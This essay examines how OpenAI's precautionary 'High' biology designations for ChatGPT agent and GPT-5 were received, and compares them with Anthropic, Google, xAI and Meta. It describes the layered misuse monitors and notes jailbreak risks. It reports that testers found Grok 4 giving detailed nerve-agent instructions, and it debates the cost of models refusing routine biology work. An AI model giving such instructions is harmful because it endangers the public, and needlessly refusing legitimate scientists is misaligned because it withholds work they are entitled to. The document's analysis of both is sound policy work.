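# How critics and biosecurity experts received OpenAI's precautionary High biology designations

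## What OpenAI announced and what the label means

In July and August 2025, OpenAI released two AI systems under safeguards it had promised for models that could help a novice build a biological weapon. It said in the accompanying documents that it had no definitive evidence that either system could give such help. The systems were ChatGPT agent, which browses the web, runs code and carries out tasks for its user, and GPT-5's reasoning model, the only GPT-5 model that OpenAI labeled High for biology. Biosecurity specialists and writers on AI disagreed about how valuable the decision was, and much of their disagreement is about a few phrases in OpenAI's documents and the policy behind them.

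### The High threshold

The policy in force at both launches was the 15 April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). It covers only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three areas where it thinks a model could contribute to harm on that scale: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical.

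A model reaches High in biology when it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" assistance is help the person would not otherwise have had. OpenAI measures it against unlimited use of the tools available in 2021, so a model could count as High even if a rival's chatbot would help just as much. A "novice" is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, which suggests a biology undergraduate more than a complete layman. The High threshold covers only known threats. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in remarks reprinted by Futurism that the company worried about people copying things experts already know well, and did not expect wholly new pathogens yet. New pathogens belong to Critical, which a model reaches if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous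 novel agent, or complete the whole process of engineering a biological threat without human involvement.

A critic on the forum LessWrong pointed out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the definition still leaves unclear whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. A model that helps a rare gifted amateur fix a single mistake might meet the first standard but fall far short of the second.

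High was the second-highest of OpenAI's risk levels, as Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported. It was also the lowest after April 2025, when OpenAI dropped the terms "low" and "medium" because they played no part in its actual work. High was therefore the first level at which the company had any obligations.

Before releasing a High model to the public, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and it must protect the model from theft. It does not have to withhold the model. At Critical, it must stop development until it has worked out what adequate safeguards would be. Staff run a set of tests, and for some of them OpenAI sets in advance the scores that would suggest a model may have crossed the threshold. A Safety Advisory Group made up of OpenAI's own leaders weighs the results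 along with everything else it knows, which OpenAI calls "holistic judgment", and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate then decides, and a committee of the board can reverse the decision. OpenAI may ask outside experts for advice, but nobody outside the company and its board has a vote.

### From May to August 2025

Anthropic, a rival developer, acted before OpenAI did. On 22 May, it announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would run under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections than it had used for any earlier model (Crouse, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, 2025).

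Four weeks later, on 18 June, OpenAI warned readers in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) to expect coming models to reach High. It placed o3, the reasoning model it then offered, below that level. In Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), Heidecke said that "some of the successors of our o3" would reach it. OpenAI also conceded that its assessments relied on hard-to-test assumptions about how someone would make a weapon, and that nobody could use the assessments to predict real misuse with confidence. It concluded that it should prepare early rather than wait for an attack before deciding how much protection was enough.

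ChatGPT agent followed on 17 July, with the first High designation OpenAI had made in biology, and GPT-5 on 7 August with the second.

### What "treat as High" commits OpenAI to

A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had "decided to treat this launch as High capability" as a precaution, although it lacked definitive evidence that the model met the threshold. Treating a model as High means deciding what protections to put around it, and OpenAI could do that without first establishing what the model can do.

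Treating a model as though it had crossed the High threshold fits OpenAI's procedure a little awkwardly. The *Preparedness Framework* gives three examples of what the advisory group may do with test results: find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for more research. Precautionary treatment is not among them, although OpenAI does not present the list as complete. The closest support is OpenAI's promise to begin work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross the threshold, even before a formal finding. With ChatGPT agent, the company went further by having the safeguards running at launch.

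OpenAI's reasons for the label changed between July and August. In July, it argued that its earlier models had already been "on the cusp" of High, that ChatGPT agent was somewhat better, and that a series of seemingly minor improvements can take a model past the threshold without any single test showing when. That is a reason to suspect that ChatGPT agent might already have crossed it. The introduction to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) repeats the July wording almost exactly, but in the biology section OpenAI gave a different reason. It described the reasoning model as still on the cusp and said it was applying the label "primarily to ensure organizational readiness" for later updates that might be stronger. The August label is therefore weaker evidence about the model it was applied to.

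Many readers took even the July label as a finding. In the Fortune article *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid dangerous bioweapon development*, Nolan (2025) wrote that the designation "means the model can provide meaningful assistance" to novices. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wrote more carefully in *Risky Business* that OpenAI believed there was a risk that the agent could do this. The system card supports NTI's reading rather than Nolan's.

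Boaz Barak and Keren Gu, who work on safety at OpenAI, made the label harder to interpret by writing on social media that the company had "classified" the agent as High. In a post that Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT Agent Is Standing By* reproduces at length, Gu defined a High model as one that, without any safety controls, could significantly lower the barriers to misuse, "even if risk isn't certain". By that definition, a model is High if it might help enough, so ChatGPT agent was High and the words "treat as" were unnecessary. The framework's wording requires that a model can help enough, and OpenAI did not know whether ChatGPT agent could. The system card follows the framework and is the more considered text, so the designations are best read as precautionary.

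### How Anthropic put it

Anthropic faced nearly the same question in May and worded its answer differently. Its threshold covers models that could significantly help people with basic scientific or technical training obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In its *System Card* (2025) for the Claude 4 models, Anthropic said it had not determined that Opus 4 passed this threshold, but that "we cannot clearly rule out ASL-3 risks". The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at the lower level because Anthropic thought it could rule them out for that model. Opus 4 had done clearly better than earlier models on some of the weapons-related tests, and several outside testers reported that it behaved unlike any model they had tried.

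Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, gave the same position in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, saying the company was not certain of the danger but had not ruled it out. Anthropic's fuller account, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), adds two practical motives. Anthropic wanted the protections ready before it needed them, and it expected to get them partly wrong at first and wanted to start fixing them. OpenAI made much the same point about readiness in August.

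A developer could truthfully say both that it has no definitive evidence that a model crosses the threshold and that it cannot rule this out, whether the chance of crossing is one in twenty or two in three. Neither company published a probability, so outsiders cannot tell from either phrase how worried to be.

The rules behind the two companies' wording differ. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the company's policy required the higher protections both when a model reached a threshold and when Anthropic had not yet shown that the model was sufficiently far below it. OpenAI's framework required safeguards for models that reached High, and left the company free to choose when it was unsure whether a model had. (Anthropic blurred this difference slightly by adding that its policy "allows" it to err on the side of caution, as if it too had a choice.) In mid-2025, someone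 who knew that a company was unsure about a new model could therefore have worked out from Anthropic's policy what Anthropic had to do, but would have had to wait for OpenAI's announcement to learn what OpenAI had decided. Anthropic also said that it might remove or adjust the protections if further tests put Opus 4 below the threshold.

### The safeguards

OpenAI and the experts it consulted expected a would-be attacker to need ChatGPT agent's help with many steps over weeks or months, so the company designed its protections mainly to stop people from extracting harmful information over a long period. The chief worry is a universal jailbreak, a single trick that gets a model to answer many different forbidden questions.

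OpenAI trained the agent to refuse all help with weaponization and to withhold detailed, usable instructions on "dual-use" biology, which is useful for both medicine and weapons. Two automated monitors check every conversation. A fast one flags biology-related content and passes it to a slower reasoning model, which assesses how dangerous the content is and determines whether the user may see it. Automated systems and human reviewers also look for suspicious accounts and ban them, and in extreme cases OpenAI may notify the police. OpenAI pays selected researchers to report universal jailbreaks so that it can patch them. To prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it restricts access to them, hardens the systems that hold them, and controls what data can leave. It was also building a program to give vetted biologists a less restricted version. Anthropic's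 measures for Opus 4 are similar. They include monitors on inputs and outputs, a bounty for jailbreaks, exemptions for vetted users, and limits on how fast data can leave the machines that store the weights.

### OpenAI's case for acting

Barak made the most direct argument for the July decision. He wrote that the old reason for dismissing biological risk, that models only repeat what a search would turn up, might have been true in 2024 but was "definitely not true today". He acknowledged that OpenAI could not say for sure that the agent would enable a novice to do severe harm, but he thought releasing it without strong mitigations would have been deeply irresponsible.

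Nolan also quotes his reason for singling out biology. Nuclear materials are hard to get, which protects everyone, but materials are less of an obstacle to making biological weapons, so security depends more on the scarcity of knowledge and laboratory skill. An agent without safeguards could narrow the knowledge gap by giving advice closer to that of a subject expert. But he does not claim that the model supplies laboratory skill. If that skill is the harder part, a novice with expert advice may still fail, and experiments would be needed to show how much the advice matters.

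Gu wrote that OpenAI's preparedness work had until then meant measuring models and planning safeguards, but that the safeguards were now "an operational requirement". Neither she nor Barak claimed proof. They argued that a mistaken precaution leads to some refused questions and some engineering work, while a mistaken release could kill people. That argument is persuasive only to the extent that the chance of harm is more than negligible and the precautions work.

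### Four objections

Critics have attacked this case at four points, and they need different evidence to make good on each.

One complaint is that outsiders cannot check OpenAI's judgment. The company set the threshold, chose the tests and weighed the results. The day after the agent's launch, Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* credited the company for its precautions but noted that the public was relying on "the good graces of AI companies". The strength of the complaint depends on which results and reasons OpenAI published, whether independent testers had enough access to reach their own view, and whether someone else would have chosen the same label from the same evidence.

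Another criticism is that OpenAI never showed that the safeguards were adequate. OpenAI made the strong claim that, with the safeguards in place, users cannot cause severe harm by the routes it had mapped. Testing that claim requires having people try to break the system, measuring how often they succeed and how quickly OpenAI fixes the flaws, and setting a standard for how much failure is tolerable. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had complained before either launch that the required level of assurance was very unclear.

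Another suspicion is that OpenAI gave up little by applying the label. In June, OpenAI said a High designation could mean delaying a release, limiting who may use a model or switching features off, even if that disappointed users. Yet it began rolling the agent out to paying subscribers on the day it announced the designation. The relevant evidence is whether OpenAI has faced delays, lost customers, spent money or turned away legitimate biologists because of the label, and whether the label has ever stopped it from doing something it wanted to do.

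The last objection is that the danger itself is doubtful. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examined that question the month before the agent came out. Test scores can show that a model knows a lot of virology, but the claim at issue is about what people can do with its help. The best evidence would come from trials in which novices attempt real laboratory work with and without a model.

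These objections come from different positions. Critics who think the safeguards are too weak usually take the danger seriously, while those who doubt the danger may think OpenAI has already done too much.

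## The experts and commentators who praised the decision

Only a few people praised OpenAI's July decision in print, most of them within days of ChatGPT agent's launch. They liked OpenAI's rule of putting safeguards in place before anyone had proved that the model needed them. None reported testing the model's biological abilities themselves.

### What they praised

Nikki Teran, a geneticist who advises NTI's biology program, gave the fullest endorsement. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, she picked out four practices for other developers to copy. OpenAI had treated ChatGPT Agent as High without waiting for definitive evidence. It had published a detailed system card and let outsiders attack the system. It planned to keep watching for misuse after launch and to patch weaknesses quickly. It had also met government researchers and non-profits that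 July to discuss how its models could help defend against biological threats.

Teran also liked the design of the safeguards. She compared them to a traffic light, with red for requests for help with a weapon, yellow for dual-use questions and green for basic science. She saw OpenAI's focus on prolonged misuse as a critical part of the system.

Her post is more cautious than its title. She wrote that the real test would be how the protections performed over the coming months, and she asked how well they would resist jailbreaks, how OpenAI would vet biologists who wanted fuller access, and how quickly it would notice and stop a malicious user. Nobody could have answered those questions from a system card in July. "Industry-leading" also only compares OpenAI with other developers, so the protections could fit that description and still be weak.

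Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes long weekly commentaries on AI, was pleased with the decision. "The time to use such safeguards is when you might need them," he wrote, and he was exasperated by people who treat a precaution as a mistake if nothing goes wrong. He added that outsiders would struggle to verify how effective OpenAI's efforts were, and that he did not expect the same approach to be enough for later models. A reader commenting under his post wondered whether the safeguards would stop anyone moderately determined.

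Mowshowitz also thought that OpenAI's decision should change how people saw Anthropic's. He could imagine someone dismissing Anthropic as paranoid or as trying to sell something, but he found neither explanation plausible for OpenAI. His argument is stronger against the charge of paranoia. If Anthropic had acted in May only because its staff are unusually anxious about AI, a rival with different staff would probably have looked at a similar model and carried on as before, but OpenAI took precautions too. The argument is weaker against the charge of marketing, because if a frightening label makes a company look impressive, OpenAI had the same reason to use one. OpenAI had also had eight weeks to watch how people received Anthropic's announcement, so the two decisions are not independent evidence.

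Transformer gave OpenAI credit and was glad that a British government institute had found weaknesses in ChatGPT agent that OpenAI then fixed. But most of its commentary was about other companies. It pointed to xAI, which had just released a powerful model with no safety information, and to companies such as Meta that publish their models' weights for anyone to download. In Transformer's view, OpenAI's good behavior did little to reassure the public about the industry, since companies that behaved worse were free to do so.

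Others who followed the launch closely did not praise the decision. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *The AI Action Plan* reported the designation and the safeguards without comment. *ChatGPT Agent*, a blog post on the system card, stressed that on OpenAI's tests for dangerous abilities, the agent had performed much like o3, which the company had placed below High.

### How much weight the praise can bear

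Teran's opinion is most useful on the design of OpenAI's system, because someone who has worked on biosecurity policy for years can tell from a document whether a company has thought about the right steps in making a weapon. She was much less able to judge how close ChatGPT agent was to the threshold, or whether the monitors caught what they should, and on both points her account follows OpenAI's. For instance, she wrote that OpenAI had "discovered" that an attacker would need weeks or months of help, but OpenAI and its advisers had concluded this by mapping out possible attacks. If they were wrong, and a few good answers would be enough, much of the design she admired guards against the wrong behavior.

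Teran has no known role at OpenAI. Two think-tank biographies, CNAS's *Nikki Teran* and IFP's *Nikki Teran*, describe a career at science-policy bodies and the funder Open Philanthropy. But in August 2026, about a year after her post, OpenAI announced grants to 14 projects, including an NTI plan for sharing information across borders about AI and biological risk. The projects share $1 million in cash, plus credits for using OpenAI's models, according to OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026). NTI's share is unclear, as Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used* noted. Such a small grant, announced a year later, is unlikely to explain what Teran wrote in 2025.

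A more plausible influence is that NTI needs AI companies to come to its meetings. Anthropic and Google DeepMind attended the first session of an international forum on AI and biology that NTI set up, and Teran has described NTI working groups that include people from major AI companies. This gives NTI some reason to encourage a company that does something right and to express its doubts politely. Mowshowitz and Transformer mentioned no ties to OpenAI in their pieces.

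The OpenAI Foundation has since made a larger grant, of $17.2 million, to SecureBio, a non-profit that also tests OpenAI's models for biological risk. SecureBio explained in *Building a three day early warning* that the money can pay only for its work on detecting outbreaks, which has separate leadership and budgets, and that the grant does not restrict what any part of SecureBio may publish. Those terms are sensible, but few people are competent to judge a biology designation, and money linked to OpenAI now supports the employer of some of them.

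### The argument from unequal costs

The case for precaution does not depend on who makes it. Mowshowitz relied on some version of Barak and Gu's comparison between the modest burden of a needless safeguard and the deaths that a missing one could allow. An attack is also irreversible, while OpenAI can remove an unnecessary safeguard later.

This sounds decisive, but it depends on several quantities that nobody knows well. Guarding the model is worthwhile when

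*p × a × s × D > C*

Here *p* is the chance that the model really is High, and *a* is the chance that an unguarded High model leads to an attack that would not otherwise have happened. *D* is the damage from such an attack, *s* is the share of those attacks that the safeguards prevent, and *C* is the total burden of the safeguards, including the research they delay.

Invented numbers can illustrate this. Suppose an attack would do $200 billion of damage, which fits OpenAI's definition of severe harm, and an unguarded High model brings a one-in-a-thousand chance of an attack each year. Suppose also that safeguards cost $20 million a year and would stop half of these attacks. If the model really is High, safeguards prevent $100 million of expected damage a year, so OpenAI should use them if it thinks the chance that the model is High is more than 20%. If the yearly chance of an attack is one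 in a hundred, that threshold falls to 2%. If it is one in ten thousand, safeguards prevent only $10 million of expected damage a year even when the model is certainly High, which is less than they cost.

Mowshowitz's rule is to act when you might need the safeguards, but it doesn't specify how likely that need must be, and OpenAI never published its own estimate. People who think an attack is very unlikely with or without AI can accept the whole argument, including the scale of the possible disaster, and still conclude that the precautions are not worth it.

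They can also dispute how much harm refusals do. A biologist whose question is refused may be working on a vaccine or trying to identify an outbreak. xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) compares the risk of helping malicious users with the risk from refusing routine biological work, which it calls "equally serious". This directly contradicts the view that one mistake does far more harm than the other. xAI's claim is hard to accept for a single refused question, but more reasonable if a model turns away thousands of scientists and outbreak monitors every week. xAI gave no estimate of either harm.

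The comparison leaves out a third option, which is to withhold the model. In the example, safeguards that stop half of all attacks still leave $100 million of expected damage a year if the model really is High. Anyone who uses this arithmetic to argue for safeguards should also apply it to the decision to release the model at all. Release may well come out ahead, since a useful product can be worth far more than that to its users, but most of the people who would die in an attack don't earn money from the product.

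The benefit also depends on what other companies do. Suppose nine in ten of the attackers whom OpenAI's safeguards would have stopped switch to an equally capable model without safeguards. The share of attacks prevented then falls from one half to one twentieth, the yearly saving falls to $10 million, and the safeguards no longer cover their cost. OpenAI's definition of High, with its 2021 baseline, does not account for this. It therefore matters whether other companies followed OpenAI's example. Teran hoped its level of care would become standard practice, and Mowshowitz thought the decision should be a wake-up call to the rest of the industry.

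### Grok 4 and the summer of 2025

Elon Musk's company xAI released its Grok 4 model the week before ChatGPT agent came out. Nolan (2025) pointed out in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* that the company had published no system card. Transformer reported that testers had since found Grok 4 willing to give detailed instructions for making two nerve agents. Futurism quoted Barak's complaint that xAI had released no information about tests for dangerous abilities, although Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and China's DeepSeek usually published system cards. A researcher at Anthropic called the release reckless. Both critics worked for competitors, but anyone could check that the card was missing. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said the company had run the tests but not published the results.

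xAI published those results in its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated 20 August, about six weeks after the launch. The version of Grok 4 in xAI's consumer apps scored 71% on the text-only questions of the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of hard practical questions about problems in virology laboratories. xAI reported a score of 22% for human experts. It named biology as its area of highest concern and said it had put filters against biological and chemical weapons on all its products, but it did not say when it switched them on. xAI added, fairly, that such tests measure knowledge that could help a weapon-maker, and that a high score does not necessarily mean more risk. Even so, the public had been using a model with these scores for about six weeks with no way of knowing what safeguards it had.

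In the meantime, Google had reported in its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, published on 1 August 2025, that its new model had enough technical knowledge about some stages of making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to reach an "early alert threshold". This threshold warns Google that a model may be approaching a critical capability level, at which it could substantially increase a poorly resourced person's ability to cause mass casualties. Google needed more study to say whether Deep Think had reached the critical level. Until then, it was taking "a precautionary approach" with extra safeguards, which it justified in an unpublished internal safety case (a structured argument that the system is safe enough). It also stressed that a real attack would require restricted materials, specialized skills and the ability to overcome repeated failures.

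In the roughly three months to late August, four companies said that their best models might have dangerous biological abilities, but they drew different conclusions. Anthropic and OpenAI treated their models as if they had crossed a threshold. Google reported an early warning. xAI reported expert-level abilities but did not say whether Grok 4 had crossed any threshold, and it judged the overall risk to be low with its protections in place.

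OpenAI probably deserves little of the credit for this. Google's model card came out 15 days after ChatGPT agent, which is hardly enough time to build and test new safeguards, and Google already had a policy of looking for early warnings. The simpler explanation is that the leading companies were building similar models and got similarly worrying results that summer. Pressure may have mattered more at xAI, whose card followed weeks of public criticism. But the critics were complaining about missing documents, which they could have done even if OpenAI hadn't called its own model High.

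### What the companies did next

In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) said it would continue to apply safeguards before its models reached critical levels, and in April 2026 it added to its policy a new kind of capability level for some types of risk. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called the new version an improvement but found that it still relied on the company's internal judgment. Helen King, a Google DeepMind vice president, said in Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) that Google's models had still not reached the critical threshold, and that the company would not launch a model that reached it unless the right safeguards were in place.

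Meta, which Transformer had criticized in July 2025 for releasing model weights, moved further. In April 2026, Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* assessed the company's new model as "high risk" in chemistry and biology before safeguards, because Meta could not rule out that the model would contribute to a serious attack. Anthropic had used very similar reasoning for Opus 4, as had OpenAI for ChatGPT agent. Meta trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, set up monitoring for persistent misuse, and released the model inside its own assistant. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) reached the same finding for the next version.

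xAI's record is less steady. In xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), published that November, the company said it was still filtering requests about biological weapons, and in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) it acknowledged that advanced models without safeguards could make such weapons easier to develop. Then, in July 2026, the company, by now called SpaceXAI, launched Grok 4.5 without the reports that a California law requires. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that it might have broken that law, according to Center for AI Safety's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*. The company has since published SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, which has a section on biology.

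SpaceXAI announced that the following model was below the company's own safety thresholds for biology, even though the model scored 67% on the VCT. In the *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, the company also wrote that its filters run on "some deployment surfaces", whereas in August 2025 it had said they ran on all of them. That may be loose wording, but read literally it means the filters cover less than before. SpaceXAI now has most of the same kinds of safeguards as its rivals, but it doesn't accept their reasons for treating a model as dangerous.

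Companies have meanwhile become more willing to release models with safeguards and less willing to promise to withhold them. In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute and several of its reviewers favor strong action on AI, which may affect the grades they give, but a change in a published policy is easy to verify.

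The largest gap is among developers that let anyone download their models, many of them Chinese. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) gave failing grades to China's DeepSeek and Zhipu, with the caveat that Chinese companies rely more on government regulation and less on the voluntary disclosure that the index rewards. A year later DeepSeek failed again, and neither it nor Alibaba answered the institute's survey. A company with a low grade for disclosure may still run safety tests. The bigger difficulty is technical. OpenAI's monitors and account bans work only because people use its models through its servers, and someone who downloads a model can run it without those safeguards.

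Mistral, a French developer that also failed, replied that businesses can add whatever controls they need to an open model, and that it is risky to let a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone. The concern about concentrated power is serious, but these controls won't stop an attacker, who will not install them on their own copy.

Meta's April report contains some evidence on how much this matters. The company tested Muse Spark and three unnamed open models on the steps where people trying to make a biological weapon are likely to get stuck. Muse Spark scored 50% and the best open model scored 56%. The difference is small and comes from one set of tests, but Meta was putting safeguards around a model that did no better on these steps than one anybody could download.

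## Whether outsiders could check the judgment

In 2025, OpenAI published more about its biology tests than most developers did, but critics still complained that nobody could check its judgment. They had no inside information, though most had read the published documents closely. They argued that a reader could know all of ChatGPT agent's published scores and still not know why OpenAI treated the agent as High when it had not treated o3 that way.

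### What OpenAI disclosed

Most of ChatGPT agent's results were close to o3's. OpenAI reported that the agent did no better than earlier models on 350 questions about problems in virology laboratories. On 108 questions about errors in published lab protocols, it scored highest of the models tested but below 42%, the median score of 19 scientists with PhDs. OpenAI also used a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing and rarely write down. Every model outscored four-fifths of PhD-level experts on that test, but none reached the experts' consensus score of 80%.

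SecureBio found the clearest difference when it tested a version of the agent that OpenAI had trained not to refuse. Its staff found the agent about as good as o3 on most tasks and better on those where searching many sources helps. From World-Class Biology, their benchmark of knowledge that only a few scientists have, they chose ten such questions that o3 usually got wrong. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 had averaged 1.5 over ten runs.

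Ten questions is a small sample. An agent with o3's average chance of 15% on each question would still get four or more right about one time in twenty. SecureBio had also picked questions on which o3 was weak and a search tool should help, so the result is a poor guide to how much better the agent was at biology overall. The comparison failed on two other benchmarks because the agent's behavior apparently changed during testing. It began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning, and its scores fell below o3's.

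OpenAI asked seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each with the agent. They saw "substantial potential" for uplift, meaning better results with the agent than with other resources. But they expected it to help mainly graduate students and researchers from neighboring fields who already had lab experience. They thought an undergraduate with some biology would still need practical skill and judgment, and that the agent's mistakes could waste months of work and thousands of dollars even for a semi-experienced person. OpenAI's High threshold concerns novices, so the experts' strongest evidence was about people with more training than that.

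With GPT-5's reasoning model, the gap to o3 almost disappeared. OpenAI printed these averages from SecureBio's tests in August:

| SecureBio test | GPT-5 reasoning model | o3 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 41.4% | 42.0% | 22.6% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 53.7% | 58.3% | 30.8% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48.0% | 49.2% | 32.4% |
| World-Class Biology | 47.6% | 44.1% | not given |

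OpenAI also had SecureBio test a version of GPT-5 without refusals, to see what the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards. That version scored 42.9% on the pathogen test, about 11 points below the ordinary version. Removing refusals shouldn't make a model know less biology, so this version probably wasn't performing at its best, and the published scores may understate the risk. OpenAI cautions that its tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do.

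### From a score to a label

OpenAI did not say in July which test result would have led it to classify ChatGPT agent as High, or which would have shown that it didn't need the extra safeguards. In August it published one indicative threshold, for a new test of 156 questions about errors in protocols that scientists had used in their own labs. The threshold was 36.4%, the score that separated the top fifth of 12 experts from the rest. GPT-5's reasoning model scored one percentage point higher than o3. OpenAI did not explain how much a score above or below the threshold counted in its decision.

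Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that tracks AI companies' safety claims, had already made this complaint about o3. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), he noted that OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of helping novices make known biological threats. Yet o3 had come close to the top of one biology test and had matched or beaten experts on three others, which looks more like evidence of danger than of safety. OpenAI did not explain why it thought o3 fell short or say what would change its mind. After ChatGPT agent came out, Stein-Perlman wrote that the link between scores and risk was still very unclear. He nevertheless rated OpenAI's work as similar in quality to Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's, and better than every other company's.

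One of the results Stein-Perlman relied on has since weakened. OpenAI first reported that o3 scored 43% on the protocol questions, just above the median expert's 42%. In July it lowered o3's score to below the expert's, after doing more to stop the model from looking up the answers. But his complaint still applies, because readers can't tell whether the difference between 41% and 43% mattered to OpenAI.

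A commenter under Stein-Perlman's post defended setting the bar high, arguing that current tests don't require a model to remember a long project or keep learning from it, so a model can beat experts on a test and still be of little practical use. That is a sensible reason to distrust high scores, and OpenAI could have stated it in a sentence. The same commenter thought it was a problem that Anthropic did not explain its own reasoning. If OpenAI discounted o3's scores because of these gaps in the tests, it's hard to see why it labeled a model with nearly the same scores High in August.

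### The objection that o3 came first

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025 without a High designation. If the agent needed safeguards in July partly because earlier models had been so close to the threshold, o3 may have needed them in April.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had made a similar argument some weeks before the agent's launch. He put the chance that o3 was above the threshold at perhaps 35%, if someone got the best possible performance out of it. His main evidence was that o3 beat expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test and that no public test pointed the other way. He thought Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 might be over their companies' thresholds too, but he did not claim that any of these models was likely to be. He acknowledged that much of his understanding of the biology was second-hand.

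Nothing OpenAI published shows that it had good evidence that o3 was not High. A precautionary label can distract from this gap, because readers who see OpenAI treat a new model as High without definitive evidence will naturally assume it had good evidence that the previous model was not. OpenAI may have lacked proof either way about o3. If so, the July announcement was partly a late correction of too little caution about o3, though it looks like extra caution about the agent. If Greenblatt's number is even roughly right, anyone who thinks a modest chance of mass deaths justifies refusing some questions should have wanted the safeguards in April.

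OpenAI has a partial defense. SecureBio thought the agent's ability to find and combine sources would be particularly useful to a malicious user, and a company that improves its models in small steps has to start applying the label at some point. This explains the agent's label better than GPT-5's. OpenAI said it labeled GPT-5 mainly to be ready for stronger updates, but that reason would also have applied to o3, which had stronger successors on the way.

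Greenblatt wanted companies in this position to state how uncertain they were, ideally with a number. He also wanted them to hire outside experts with no stake in the result to examine the decision and publish their own view. If a company released a model before its safeguards were ready, he argued, it should say how many deaths it expected as a result and why the release was still worthwhile. A commenter replied, surely correctly, that no legal department would sign such a statement. Another worried that admitting the danger would attract people who wanted to exploit it. This led to a more practical suggestion, that companies report the danger to an independent third party and let it decide what to publish.

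### Whether the tests measure the risk

Even if OpenAI had published everything, readers might not have been able to tell whether o3 was High. A month before ChatGPT agent came out, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed eight AI companies' biology tests for the research group Epoch AI in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. About half of OpenAI's tests were sets of questions with fixed answers, and models were already scoring near the maximum on most of the public ones. Ho and Berg thought a low score on such a test would be reassuring but a high one would be ambiguous, because making a weapon takes much more than answering questions.

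Outsiders knew much less about the other tests. Anthropic, for example, had measured how well people could plan to acquire a bioweapon with a model's help. People using only the internet scored 25%. Anthropic would have worried if people using the model had scored five times that, which implies a score of 125%, but it did not say whether scores could go above 100%. Ho and Berg still thought that Anthropic shared more than any other company. Anthropic described ten biology tests for Claude Opus 4, while OpenAI described four for o3. Ho and Berg concluded that outsiders could do little more than trust the companies, which have a reason to test lightly because a worrying result means extra work and restrictions.

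Ho and Berg did not think the tests gave strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to build bioweapons. They still judged that Anthropic was "largely justified" in activating ASL-3, because the tests were also too weak to rule the danger out. The same reasoning supports OpenAI's decision in July to label ChatGPT agent High, but it doesn't support leaving o3 without the label, since a test that is too weak to show danger is usually also too weak to show safety. Outsiders therefore needed to see OpenAI's evidence about o3 even more than its evidence about ChatGPT agent.

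### A standard for reporting

Some of these gaps would be easy to close. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a checklist of 28 things that a developer should report about its chemical and biological benchmarks. They consulted 23 experts, some of them at AI companies. Under one item, the developer should report which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability, and whether it chose them before running the test. In their invented example, a developer decides beforehand that a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, would be strong evidence that a model can't solve lab problems like an expert. A higher score would only be a reason to test further. The checklist covers only reporting, so a developer could do well on it by fully describing poor tests.

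In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the checklist to three reports from spring 2025. OpenAI's card for o3 at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to its protocol test, and 8 of 22 for its long-form questions about creating a biological threat. The best result for any single test was 11 of 23 in Anthropic's report and 5 of 19 in Google's. None of the three companies printed an example question or specified what evidence would have overturned its conclusions. Reed and colleagues did not score the cards for ChatGPT agent or GPT-5.

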